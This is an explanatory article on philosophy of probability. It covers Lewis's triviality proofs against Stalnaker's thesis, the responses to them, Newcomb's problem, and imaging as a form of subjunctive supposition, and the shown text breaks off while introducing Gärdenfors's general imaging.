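# David Lewis's Triviality Results and Imaging: From Probabilities of Conditionals to Causal Decision Theory

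## Conditionals, conditional probability and two ways of supposing

David Lewis's triviality results are proofs that the probability of a sentence of the form "if A, then C" cannot always equal the conditional probability of C given A, contrary to what several philosophers had proposed. Lewis (1941–2001), an American philosopher, published the first two proofs in 1976, in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. In the same paper he introduced imaging, a way of supposing that something is true by moving the probability of every possible situation to the most similar situation where the supposition holds. Philosophers later used imaging as one way to state causal decision theory, the view that a rational person judges an act by what it would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, ranks acts by how strongly each one indicates good outcomes.

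### Worlds and probabilities

A possible world is a way things might be, specified in every detail. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. For one roll of a die, most of the detail is irrelevant, so six worlds are enough, one for each number that might come up. "An even number comes up" is then the set of worlds 2, 4 and 6, and "a six comes up" is the set containing only world 6.

Probability here measures degree of belief. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis treats a believer's probabilities as a distribution over possible worlds, with propositions as sets of worlds. Someone who thinks the die is fair gives each of the six worlds 1/6, so P(even) is 1/2 and P(six) is 1/6.

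The conditional probability of C given A is a ratio:

P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), defined when P(A) is above zero.

The conditional probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditionalizing P on A means giving every proposition C the new probability P(C|A). A person who learns only that the number is even sets the probabilities of worlds 1, 3 and 5 to zero and scales up the others, raising those of worlds 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3 each.

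The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, uses bets to justify treating this ratio as the probability of a six *if* the number is even. A bet on a six, on condition that the number is even, wins on 6, loses on 2 or 4, and is called off if the number is odd. A gambler can build the same bet out of two ordinary ones. With a fair die, the fair odds are 5 to 1 for a six and 1 to 1 for an odd number, and she puts $1 on each. On an odd number she wins $1 and loses $1. On a six she wins $5 and loses $1, for a gain of $4, and on a 2 or a 4 she loses both dollars. Together, the two bets amount to a $2 bet that pays 2 to 1 and counts only if the number is even, and 2 to 1 is the fair odds for a probability of 1/3.

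The ratio has no value when P(A) is zero, which Stalnaker thought was a serious limitation. Someone can be certain that Kennedy was assassinated and still think it highly probable that he would otherwise have won the 1964 election.

### Indicative and counterfactual conditionals

Nearly everyone accepts the sentence "If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did", because the play exists and somebody wrote it. Hardly anyone accepts "If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, someone else would have", because it seems that nobody would have. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, written A → C, and the second is a counterfactual, or subjunctive, conditional, written A □→ C. The philosopher Ernest Adams illustrated the difference in 1970 with a pair of sentences that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). A person can believe that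 if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, and deny that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, explains that the two kinds of sentence reflect two kinds of supposition. When we suppose indicatively that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, we treat this as if it were a discovery about the actual world, where the play exists. When we suppose it subjunctively, we imagine history taking a different course and ask what would have followed.

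Conditional probability fits indicative supposition well. Suppose a reader gives probability 0.98 to Shakespeare's having written *Hamlet*, 0.02 to someone else's having written it, and 0 to its never having been written. Given that Shakespeare didn't write it, the probability that someone else did is 0.02/0.02, or 1. Worlds without *Hamlet* stay at probability 0, because conditionalizing only rescales the probabilities the reader already has. But on the subjunctive supposition that Shakespeare hadn't written it, the same reader is nearly sure that there would have been no *Hamlet*. Subjunctive supposition therefore needs a different formula, and imaging is one candidate.

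Indicative supposition is central to testing hypotheses. On Schwarz's account, evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more probable supposing the hypothesis is true than supposing it is false. People use subjunctive supposition to plan, explain and assign blame. For example, to decide whether a driver is liable for a crash, a court asks what would have happened if the driver had braked.

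Grammar is at best a rough guide to which kind of supposition a conditional expresses. A man outside an unsafe building tells his friend, "If you go in you will get hurt." The friend stays out, the roof falls in, and the man says, "If you had gone in you would have got hurt. I told you so." He seems to be repeating himself, although he has moved from "will" to "would". Some philosophers conclude that conditionals with "will" belong with the counterfactuals, but Edgington, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, disagrees. The dispute has some bearing on decisions, because people making them mostly ask what *will* happen if they do this or that, and the verb alone may not show which kind of supposition they have in mind.

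### Why Stalnaker's thesis looked right

Logic textbooks treat "if A, C" as false when A is true and C is false, and as true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional, A ⊃ C. It works in mathematics but does badly with uncertain beliefs. "If the die lands on 1, it lands on 6" is absurd, but the material conditional is false only if the die lands on 1, so its probability is 5/6. More generally, anyone who thinks A improbable has to think A ⊃ C probable, whatever C is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who expects the Republicans to lose an election and rejects the claim that if they win they will double income tax. Her opinions are sensible, but the material account makes them grossly inconsistent.

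Conditional probability gives the right verdicts here. The probability of a 6 given a 1 is zero. For "If the number is even, it's a six", the conditional probability is 1/3, which is what most people would say, while the material conditional has probability 2/3. Edgington (1986) observes more generally that judgements of how probable it is that if A, B seem to coincide with judgements of the probability of B given A.

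Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already described the procedure in a passage published in 1931 and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. Two people are arguing about whether q if p, and neither knows whether p. Ramsey says that they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge, argue about q on that basis, and so settle how strongly to believe q given p. If p turns out to be false, these degrees of belief are void. If either person is already certain that p is false, the question means nothing to them except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. This procedure, called the Ramsey test, inspired both Adams and Stalnaker, who developed it in different ways.

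In *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams (1965) proposed judging inferences with conditionals by whether the premises justify the conclusion, rather than whether they guarantee its truth. Adams's thesis is that an indicative conditional "if A, then C" is assertable to the degree P(C|A).

Adams had direct evidence for his thesis from cases where people would or wouldn't be willing to assert a given conditional. He also had indirect evidence from inferences. According to Lewis, the inferences with conditionals that seem valid are just the ones that preserve assertability, meaning that the conclusion can be brought as close to full assertability as one likes by making the premises assertable enough. For example, the step from "She didn't touch the wire" to "If she touched the wire, she got a shock" can never lead from truth to falsehood if "if" is the material conditional, but nobody reasons this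 way. Adams's thesis explains why. A person may be 99% sure that she didn't touch the wire and also sure that the wire was dead. In that case the premise is highly assertable, but the conclusion has a conditional probability of zero.

Lewis was convinced. Ten years after his first proofs, Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, still called Adams's thesis well established. What puzzled him was why it should hold. Speakers normally assert a sentence when they think it probably true, so the assertability of an ordinary sentence goes by its probability of truth. Why should "if" be an exception? The "most pleasing explanation", in Lewis's phrase, is that there is no exception, because the meaning of "if" guarantees that the two quantities are equal:

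P(A → C) = P(C|A) whenever P(A) is above zero.

This equation is Stalnaker's thesis. It is stronger than Adams's, which concerns when to assert a conditional and is compatible with the view that conditionals are neither true nor false. (The labels vary. Bradley gives the name "Adams's Thesis" to the equation itself, which he regards as strongly supported by introspection and by empirical evidence about hypothetical reasoning.)

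Stalnaker proposed the equation in 1970 as a way of finding out what conditionals mean. Philosophers had many rival logics of "if" and only vague intuitions to choose between them, whereas the mathematics of probability was well established. He therefore introduced the conditional as a proposition whose probability is the conditional probability of its consequent given its antecedent. To adapt his example, the probability of "If the Republicans nominate Nixon, Johnson will win" should equal the conditional probability that Johnson will win given that they nominate Nixon. Stalnaker wanted to cover counterfactuals too, so he adapted from Karl Popper an extended notion of conditional probability that has a value even when P(A) is zero.

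If the proposal had worked, a single account would have given the meaning of "if" and the probabilities of conditionals, and explained how conditionals combine with other sentences. People deny conditionals, join them with "and", and put them inside other conditionals, as in "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile", said of a glass that someone had been holding above the floor. If conditionals are propositions like any other, the ordinary rules of probability apply to all such compounds without further stipulation.

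Some care was necessary even so. The equation fixes the probability of a conditional in the believer's present state, and leaves open how probable the conditional is on some further supposition B. An obvious rule is

P(A → C | B) = P(C | A and B).

Stalnaker rejected the rule that P(A → C | B) = P(C | A and B) as too strong. If A is certainly false, not-A has probability 1 and conditionalizing on it changes nothing, so P(A → C) equals P(A → C | not-A). By the rule, that is the probability of C given the contradiction "A and not-A", which is always 1 in his system, so every counterfactual would be certain. Stalnaker instead required that the simple equation also hold within each hypothetical state of belief. The rejected rule reappears in Lewis's proofs, restricted to cases where "A and B" has positive probability.

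Stalnaker's requirements yielded the same logic of conditionals that he and Richmond Thomason had already developed using possible worlds. In their account, "if A, C" is true when C is true in the world most like the actual one among the worlds where A is true. Stalnaker took the fact that two independent approaches led to the same axioms as further support for his analysis.

It was weaker support than it looked. Agreement about which inferences are valid doesn't show that the two approaches assign the same probabilities. And the probability functions that Stalnaker constructed in his proof to obey the equation take only the values 0 and 1, so they represent believers who are certain about everything. This left open whether the equation could hold for a believer with doubts, and Lewis's proofs showed that it couldn't for any "if" with a fixed meaning.

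According to Schwarz's *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, Lewis himself proposed, in an abandoned textbook manuscript from 1969, that the probability of a conditional equals the corresponding conditional probability. On this proposal, the conditional has the truth conditions of A ⊃ C and a "presupposition" that A is true, and its probability is the probability of A ⊃ C given A.

### Newcomb's problem

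Anyone who weighs an act has to suppose performing it, so a theory of choice needs a theory of supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam then studying is wasted effort, that if he is going to fail it is wasted effort too, and that he had therefore better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass. A natural repair is to weight each outcome by its probability given the act, which yields the act's evidential expected utility:

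V(A) = the sum, over the possible states S, of P(S|A) × the value of (A and S).

The states are alternatives, such as passing and failing, of which exactly one obtains. Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing an act whose V is highest. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped found causal decision theory, described V in 1978 as a measure of news value, roughly how welcome it would be to learn that one had performed the act.

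The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which this rule conflicts with another plausible one, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act she chooses.

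| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar is worth the same to her, the calculation is short:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who maximizes V takes one box and forgoes the visible $1,000. With these prizes, the predictor only has to be more than 50.05% accurate for taking one box to have the higher V. The probabilities in the formula are ordinary conditional probabilities, so the agent supposes each act indicatively, as a piece of news, and the news that she takes one box is excellent evidence that the million is there.

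Causal decision theorists object that the opaque box already either contains the million or doesn't, and that nothing the agent does now can change this. In either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

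## Lewis's triviality proofs and the ways round them

In each of his proofs, Lewis assumes that Stalnaker's thesis is true and derives a falsehood from it.

### The 1976 proof

Lewis's argument, reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, starts with any probability function P and any A and C such that "A and C" and "A and not-C" both have positive probability.

1. P(A → C) = P(C|A). This is Stalnaker's thesis, applied to P.
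2. P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1. Conditionalizing P on C yields another probability function, and the thesis applies to that one too.
3. P(A → C | not-C) = P(C | A and not-C) = 0, by the same reasoning with not-C.
4. P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not-C) × P(not-C). The laws of probability guarantee this for any proposition.
5. P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C), from steps 2, 3 and 4.
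6. P(C|A) = P(C), from steps 1 and 5.

By step 6, A has no bearing on the probability of C, whatever A and C are. Let P be the beliefs of someone about to throw a fair die, let A be "an even number comes up" and let C be "a six comes up". The thesis requires P(A → C) to be 1/3, but step 5 makes it 1/6. Boylan and Mandelkern give a more everyday example in *Triviality and Tenability*. By step 5, "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off" is exactly as probable as "The airbag will go off", which is very improbable on most days.

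In the die example, no single set of worlds can give the conditional the right probability both before and after someone learns that the number isn't six. World 6 has probability 1/6, so if the conditional has probability 1/3, it must also be true in some worlds where the number isn't six. But someone who has learned that the number isn't six should assign the conditional a probability of 0, so it must be false in every world where the number isn't six.

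The contradiction needs a language with some variety in it. Suppose that C, D and E are possible sentences, no two of which can be true together. Let P give each of them positive probability, and let A be "C or D". Then P(C|A) is greater than P(C), and step 6 is false. Lewis calls a language trivial if it doesn't contain three such sentences, and his first result is that only a trivial language can have a conditional that satisfies the thesis for every probability function. (If all the sentences of a language are either necessary or impossible, the material conditional will do.)

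Many probability functions, however, may not describe the beliefs of any possible person, and the thesis only has to hold for those that do. Lewis's second result covers this narrower class, the belief functions. It assumes that the class is closed under conditionalizing, meaning that a believer who conditionalizes on something she thought possible still has a belief function. The six steps then work as before. In this result "trivial" describes the functions, none of which gives positive probability to three mutually exclusive propositions. Each function therefore takes at most four values (0, 1, some x and 1 − x). The beliefs of someone who thinks that any of three horses could win a race don't fit a function this simple.

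The second result therefore has three assumptions besides the thesis: the arrow has one fixed meaning for all believers, conditionals obey the ordinary laws of probability, and conditionalizing leads from one belief function to another. Critics have attacked all three, and Lewis thought he had made the last one too strong.

### Limited evidence and uncertain evidence

The proof conditionalizes on both C and not-C. But a person's total evidence is normally very specific, and the negation of a specific proposition is not. If someone sees a six on a throw of a die, "I see a six" could be all she learns, but "I don't see a six" could hardly be all she learns from any throw, because she would see some other number. Lewis accepted this objection in 1986 and replaced C and not-C with a finite partition of evidence propositions, exactly one of which the believer will learn.

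For the new proof he needs an A that is compatible with every possible piece of evidence. "An even number comes up" doesn't qualify, since seeing a 1 rules it out. Suppose instead that the die has a 1/2 probability of being loaded, and that a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. The overall probability of a six is then 1/3. Consider "If the die is loaded, it lands on six". The thesis implies that its probability is 1/2 now, and that it will be 1 for a believer who sees a six and 0 for one who sees any other number. But its present probability must also be the average of those later values, weighted by the probability of each observation, and that average is 1/3, not 1/2. This is Lewis's third result. The sum in step 4 now has more terms, but the new ones are all zero.

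Another objection is that nobody should conditionalize on evidence, because doing so means becoming certain of it. One would then be ready to bet at any odds that one hadn't misread the die. The change is also irreversible, since no later conditionalizing can raise a probability from zero. Lewis maintained that an ideally rational agent would conditionalize anyway, because such an agent never mistakes the evidence and would waste money by insuring against mistakes. For ordinary people, he conceded the point and turned to a rule from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey that doesn't require certainty.

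Suppose that a glimpse of the die raises the probability of C by x without making C certain. Under Jeffrey's rule the probability of not-C falls by x, and every probability conditional on C or on not-C stays the same. For any proposition B, the new probability is

P_x(B) = P(B) + x × [P(B|C) − P(B|not-C)].

So as x grows, the probability of B changes at a constant rate. A conditional probability is a ratio of two such quantities, so its rate of change generally varies. If successive glimpses raise the probability of a six from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 2/3, the probability of a six given that the die is loaded goes from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5. The first increase is 1/6 and the second is 2/15. No proposition with a fixed meaning can have these probabilities, because equal steps in x have to change its probability by equal amounts.

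Lewis's fourth result is the general case. He writes out the thesis for P and for P_x and collects the terms that contain x. The equation can hold over a range of values of x only if

[P(A|C) − P(A|not-C)] × [P(A → C|C) − P(A → C|not-C)] = 0.

He chooses an A whose probability given C differs from its probability given not-C, so the first bracket isn't zero. The second must therefore be zero, so the probability of the conditional stays the same however strongly the evidence favours C. But P(C|A) rises as C becomes more probable, so it can't stay equal to the probability of the conditional.

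Updates on propositions other than C and its negation can also separate the probability of A → C from the probability of C given A. Boylan and Mandelkern describe one on "A, or else A → C". Suppose the thesis holds for someone about to throw the die, so that "If it's even, it's a six" has probability 1/3, and that the conditional is true at an even world just when the number is six. Learning "It's even, or else the conditional is true" eliminates only the odd worlds where the conditional is false. The probability of the conditional rises to 1/2, while the probability of a six given an even number stays at 1/3. *A misleading triviality argument* quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, who concludes that the thesis may hold for a single probability function but is "easily torn asunder".

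Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that the thesis's failure after an update counts against it only on an implausibly strong view of what makes something a requirement of rationality, and that Lewis himself later gave up this view in other contexts. Some plausible requirements lapse when people get certain evidence. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, for instance, people should match their beliefs to known chances, so someone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads probability 1/2. But the principle doesn't apply to someone who has seen the coin land. Fitelson also proposes a simple model of the probabilities of conditionals that satisfies the equation and avoids all the existing triviality results.

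A weaker requirement removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why the intuitions behind the thesis seem to persist. For example, a person who has learned that the die didn't land on six gives "If it's even, it's a six" probability 0, as the thesis predicts.

### Hájek's counting argument

In 1989 Hájek found an argument that uses only one probability function and no updating. Suppose one of three tickets will win a prize, each with probability 1/3. The probability that ticket 1 wins, given that ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, is 1/2. But there are only eight propositions about which ticket wins, and each has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. None has probability 1/2, so none can be what "If ticket 1 or 2 wins, ticket 1 wins" means. Letting the meaning of "if" vary from one believer to the next doesn't help, because no available proposition has the right probability even for this one believer.

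The example is typical. Hájek shows in *The fall of Adams thesis* that a probability function with a finite range always has more distinct conditional probabilities than distinct probabilities of conditionals. Some conditional probabilities therefore don't equal the probability of any conditional.

Supplying more propositions avoids this problem. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, showed how to do this in 1976, and Boylan and Mandelkern present a simplified version of his construction. They replace each world with the set of sequences that begin with that world and then list all the others in some order. The probability of a sequence is the probability of drawing the worlds in that order without replacement. A → C is true at a sequence if the first A-world in it is a C-world. With three equally likely tickets, there are six sequences, each with probability 1/6. Ticket 1 comes before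 ticket 2 in three of them, so "If ticket 1 or 2 wins, ticket 1 wins" has probability 1/2, which equals the conditional probability that ticket 1 wins given that ticket 1 or 2 wins.

The drawback is that when ticket 3 wins, the conditional is true in one sequence and false in another, even though everything that happens in the lottery is the same in both. Anyone who believes in these propositions must either accept a further fact about which ticket is next in line or treat the sequences as a mere device.

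The enlarged space also has conditional probabilities, and Hájek's argument applies to them too. Węgrecki and Wroński (2022) show how to extend any finite probability space to a larger finite one where the thesis holds for conditionals built from the original propositions and nested up to any chosen depth. They think this softens the triviality results, and it does, because most conditionals people assert are simple.

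There is independent reason to think that the thesis is wrong about nested conditionals. Boylan and Mandelkern use the 1980 American election, with Ronald Reagan and John Anderson as the two Republicans. Suppose Reagan has a 0.7 probability of winning, the Democrat Jimmy Carter 0.25 and Anderson 0.05. "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" seems certain. Yet by the thesis, the inner conditional, "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", has probability 0.05/0.3, or 1/6. A Republican victory has probability 0.75, so the probability of the inner conditional given a Republican victory is at most (1/6)/0.75, or 2/9. By the thesis, that is also the most probable the whole conditional can be.

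### Conditionals that depend on the believer's evidence

Adding more propositions answers Hájek's argument but not Lewis's, which relies on the meaning of "if" staying fixed while beliefs change. Lewis wrote in 1986 that his arguments did not affect the alternative, an "if" whose meaning varies with the probability function.

Boylan and Mandelkern show that step 3 of Lewis's proof is false. Let E be the believer's total evidence, and let A →_E C be true at a sequence when the first world where both A and E hold is a C-world. Before the die is thrown, "If it's even, it's a six" is true in the sequences where 6 comes before 2 and 4, so its probability is 1/3. Someone who then learns that the number isn't six should give that same proposition probability 1/5, contrary to step 3. But because her evidence has changed, the sentence now expresses a different proposition when she says it, and that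 proposition has probability 0. Her opinion about the sentence is therefore right both before and after she learns this.

Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker’s Thesis in Context*, defends a version of this view. On his principle, the probability of A →_E C equals P(C|A) only for a believer whose total evidence is E. Bacon argues that the stronger thesis looks true because people nearly always judge conditionals relative to the evidence they have, which is exactly when the equation holds.

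To separate the two principles, he describes a speaker and a hearer with different evidence. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that someone flipped a fair coin today, and he gives "If someone flipped it, it landed heads" probability 1/2. He also knows that Alice receives a message only if the coin landed tails. She can truly say the same sentence if she receives no message, but it would be false if she said it after receiving one. What Alice would express is therefore true unless the coin landed tails, so Bob should give it probability 0.95, even though he still gives probability 1/2 to what he himself would express with the sentence.

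One worry is that people with different evidence could no longer disagree about a conditional, or even know what the other person meant. Bacon replies that what Alice expresses depends on how her evidence varies from world to world, and Bob knows this pattern without knowing whether she received the message. This reply works well when the pattern is public, as it is here, but strangers arguing about an election may not know so much about each other. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, raise a further difficulty, which arises because people aren't always in a position to know what their own evidence is.

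Bacon also departs from the usual picture of conditionals by replacing similarity with a probabilistic account of selection. On his account, the world that determines whether a conditional is true can't in general be the one most similar to the actual world.

Some judgements don't fit even the restricted thesis. In another of Boylan and Mandelkern's cases, a coin toss decides which of two urns David will draw a marble from. The first urn holds eight red and two black marbles, all spotted. The second holds two red and eight black, none spotted. Eight of the ten red marbles are spotted, so the conditional probability that David's marble is spotted, given that it is red, is 0.8. But it is also natural to reason that "If David picks a red marble, it will be spotted" is true if he draws from the first urn and false if he draws from the second, which gives the sentence a probability of 0.5. Boylan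 and Mandelkern don't think this second answer is a mistake. If they are right, context can change which facts a speaker holds fixed as well as whose evidence counts.

### Conditionals without ordinary truth values

Adams instead held that conditionals are neither true nor false. He still spoke of their probabilities, but these aren't probabilities of truth and don't obey the usual laws. Lewis agreed that his proofs don't apply to this position. He added that denying that conditionals are true or false isn't enough to escape the proofs, because they rely on the laws of probability, not on any link between probability and truth. Step 4 treats "A → C and C" as a proposition and adds its probability to that of "A → C and not-C". A follower of Adams must either ban such conjunctions or refuse to add their probabilities.

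Russell and Hawthorne doubt that either restriction is enough. Their shorter proof considers only the case where the consequent, C, is false. By the thesis, the conditional has probability 0 given not-C. The conditional is therefore incompatible with not-C, so it implies C. Anyone who learned "If Andrew is at the talk, he's happy" could then conclude that Andrew is happy, even without knowing whether he went. This argument doesn't add probabilities, and it doesn't use a conjunction containing a conditional unless the ratio definition of conditional probability introduces one. They suggest that Adams's defenders should instead question assumptions about learning, such as that the order in which people learn two things makes no difference.

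Lewis's own objection to the no-truth-value view was that it would make too much existing work unusable. Philosophers know a good deal about how the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts, but none of this applies if some of the parts have no truth value.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proposed a compromise in 1936, as Schwarz explains. On his account, "if A, C" is true when A and C are both true, false when A is true and C is false, and undefined when A is false. Its probability is the probability that it is true given that it is true or false. For simple conditionals, this is P(C|A) by definition. For a roll of a fair die, "If it's even, it's a six" is true on 6, false on 2 and 4, and undefined on odd numbers, so its probability is 1/3.

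Step 4 fails on this account too. Suppose, with de Finetti, that a conjunction is true only when both parts are true, and false whenever either part is false. "If it's even, it's a six, and it's a six" has probability 1/6. "If it's even, it's a six, and it's not a six" is never true, so it has probability 0. The two probabilities add up to 1/6, but the conditional has probability 1/3.

A good rule for "and" is hard to find. Under de Finetti's rule, nobody can truly say "If it's even, I'll win, and if it's odd, you'll win", because one half is always undefined. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2021) tentatively let a conjunction be true when one part is true and the other undefined. Schwarz objects that joining a tautology to a conditional with "and" then turns it into a material conditional. Adding "Either it's a six or it isn't, and" before "If it's even, it's a six" would raise the probability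 from 1/3 to 2/3.

Lewis's abandoned proposal of 1969, on which "if A, C" presupposes A, resembles de Finetti's. Daniel Nolan, reviewing Lewis's posthumous manuscripts in 2026, wrote that the proposal fails for the same reasons as many other accounts, especially for embedded conditionals. But Schwarz thinks the proposal, though incomplete, survives the triviality proofs, because the quantity Lewis defined isn't a probability in the ordinary sense and so needn't satisfy step 4.

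Schwarz is right that the theorems can't refute a proposal that violates their assumptions, and nested conditionals may even favour it. If "if A, then if B, C" presupposes both A and B, its probability is P(C | A and B), which is the right answer for Reagan and Anderson. Presuppositions are also more flexible than third truth values. A theorist could let incompatible presuppositions cancel each other in a conjunction, but preserve a sentence's presuppositions when it is conjoined with a tautology. But Lewis never supplied general rules for this. Speakers who say "if A, C" also don't presuppose A in the ordinary sense, and no listener would protest that A was news to them. Nolan's criticism therefore still has some force, because the proposal is unfinished for embedded conditionals.

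### Lewis and Jackson on assertability

Lewis chose to keep both truth and ordinary probability. In 1976 he held that an indicative conditional has the truth conditions of A ⊃ C, and that its assertability differs from its probability because of the way people converse. The difference is easy to calculate:

P(A ⊃ C) − P(C|A) = P(not-A) × P(not-C|A).

The probability of A ⊃ C is much higher than the probability of C given A when A is improbable and C is improbable given A. The speaker then believes A ⊃ C mainly because she believes not-A, and saying not-A would be more informative and less misleading. Lewis admitted that the same reasoning proves too much. If C is highly probable by itself, it should be pointless to say "if A, C" instead of C, yet a pessimistic student can properly say "I'll flunk if I study and I'll flunk if I don't". He concluded that convention must reinforce the tendency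 to avoid the conditional in the first case but not in the second.

By 1986 Lewis preferred an explanation by the philosopher Frank Jackson. People often say something weaker than they believe so that it stays useful to a listener who knows more. A statement is robust with respect to A if it is highly probable and would stay so given A. For Jackson, "if" conventionally signals that A ⊃ C is robust with respect to A. Since P(A ⊃ C | A) equals P(C|A), Adams's thesis follows. Jackson's account also explains remarks like "Fred won't study, and if he does he still won't pass". On Lewis's earlier account the speaker should have stopped after the first clause, but on Jackson's she adds the second for anyone who thinks Fred may study after all.

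Lewis added that the high conditional probability signalled by "if" is usually, but not always, a guide to what the speaker would think after learning A. "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it" is sensible to say, because a KGB competent enough to install a president could presumably hide the fact. But anyone who learned that Reagan worked for the KGB would believe it, and would drop the conditional.

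Both accounts give conditionals the wrong probabilities, or at least surprising ones. "If the number is even, it's a six" has probability 2/3, and Lewis and Jackson have to say that people who answer 1/3 are reporting how assertable the sentence is, even when asked how likely it is to be true. Compounds of conditionals are also awkward for both accounts. Lewis noticed that people become more willing to deny a conditional as its assertability falls, regardless of how probable its negation is. On the material account, "It's not the case that if the number is even, it's a six" is true only if the die lands on 2 or 4, which has probability 1/3.

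## Imaging: moving probability to the nearest worlds

Lewis proved that conditionalizing on A can't in general give C the probability of "if A, C". A different way of revising probabilities, which he called imaging, does so for Stalnaker's conditional. He described it in the last part of the 1976 paper.

To image P on A, move each world's probability to the nearest A-world, meaning the most similar world where A is true. For now, assume that every world has exactly one nearest A-world. If A is already true at a world, that world is its own nearest A-world, so it keeps its probability and may receive more. Worlds where A is false end up with nothing. Writing w_A for the nearest A-world to w,

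P_A(C) = the sum of P(w) over all worlds w such that C is true at w_A.

Take three worlds, with w2 the nearest A-world to w3:

| World | A | C | P | P conditionalized on A | P imaged on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | 0.5 | 5/7 | 0.5 |
| w2 | true | false | 0.2 | 2/7 | 0.5 |
| w3 | false | either | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging moves the 0.3 from w3 to w2, so C has probability 0.5. Conditionalizing divides 0.5 by 0.7 and gives C probability 5/7, or about 0.71.

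Imaging can also raise a probability from zero, which the *Hamlet* case requires. If the nearest worlds where Shakespeare didn't write the play are worlds without it, imaging moves the reader's 0.98 probability that he wrote it to those worlds. The reader is then nearly sure that there would have been no *Hamlet*, as she should be. Imaging works even when P(A) is zero, as long as A is possible, so someone certain that Kennedy was assassinated can still image on his having survived.

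### Two kinds of minimal change

Imaging and conditionalizing both make A certain, and Lewis thought that each could be said to change the believer's opinions as little as possible. Conditionalizing preserves the ratios between the probabilities of propositions that imply A, so in the example w1 remains two and a half times as probable as w2. But it in effect gives w1 about 0.21 of the 0.3 that w3 loses, although w2 is more similar to w3. Imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds", in Lewis's words, but it makes w1 and w2 equally probable. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) call the minimal change made by conditionalizing global, because it concerns the probability function as a whole, and the one made by imaging local, because it works world by world.

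The difference affects how to read Stalnaker's version of the Ramsey test, in which people add the antecedent to their beliefs and then adjust the others for consistency. Lewis accepted the test for Stalnaker's conditional if the pretended adjustment is imaging, but he objected that Stalnaker's wording suggests the adjustment people would make if they really learned the antecedent. Someone who learns A should conditionalize, and so give C probability 5/7.

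### Why imaging matches Stalnaker's conditional

Stalnaker's conditional "if A, C" is true at w exactly when C is true at w_A. Its probability is therefore the sum of P(w) over the worlds w for which C is true at w_A, which is the definition of P_A(C). In the example, the conditional is true at w1, where A and C are both true. It is false at w2 and w3, because w2 is the nearest A-world to both and C is false there. Its probability is 0.5, the same as the probability of C after imaging.

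The triviality proof doesn't carry over to imaging, because its second step fails. In that step, "if A, C" has probability 1 for anyone who has learned C. Suppose C is true at w3. Someone who learns C rules out w2 and gives w1 probability 5/8 and w3 probability 3/8. If she then images on A, the 3/8 moves to w2, where C is false. For her, both the Stalnaker conditional and C imaged on A have probability 5/8.

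Lewis also proved a converse. If some method of revision turns any P into a new function P_A, and some conditional always has the probability P_A(C), then that conditional is a Stalnaker conditional. Consider a believer who is certain that w is the actual world. She gives every proposition, including the conditional, probability 0 or 1, so P_A(C) is also 0 or 1 whatever C is. If P_A gave positive probability to two worlds, some proposition would be true at one and false at the other, and would have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. So P_A must be concentrated on a single world, w_A. The conditional is then true at w exactly when C is true at w_A, which is the truth condition for a Stalnaker conditional.

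The result also holds for believers who are uncertain which world is actual. Their probability for the conditional is the sum of P(w) over the worlds where it is true, so their revised probability for C must be the one that imaging gives. Schwarz lists the assumptions Lewis needs to show that w_A behaves as a nearest world should: revising on A makes A certain, changes nothing if A was already certain, and gives the same result as revising on B if revising on either one makes the other certain.

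### The untossed coin and general imaging

Given the converse, anyone who wants such a conditional can hardly avoid assuming a single nearest world, but the assumption has implausible consequences. Schwarz considers whether a coin in his pocket, which he didn't toss, would have landed heads if he had tossed it. A person could know all the laws of nature and the complete physical state of the universe at every time, and apparently still not know the answer. But under imaging, anyone certain which world is actual must also be certain how the coin would have landed, because all her probability moves to the single nearest world where he tosses it.

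The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors dropped the assumption in *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982). In his general imaging, a world's probability may be divided among several A-worlds. The formula is

P_A(w) = the sum, over all worlds v, of P(v) × T_A(v, w),

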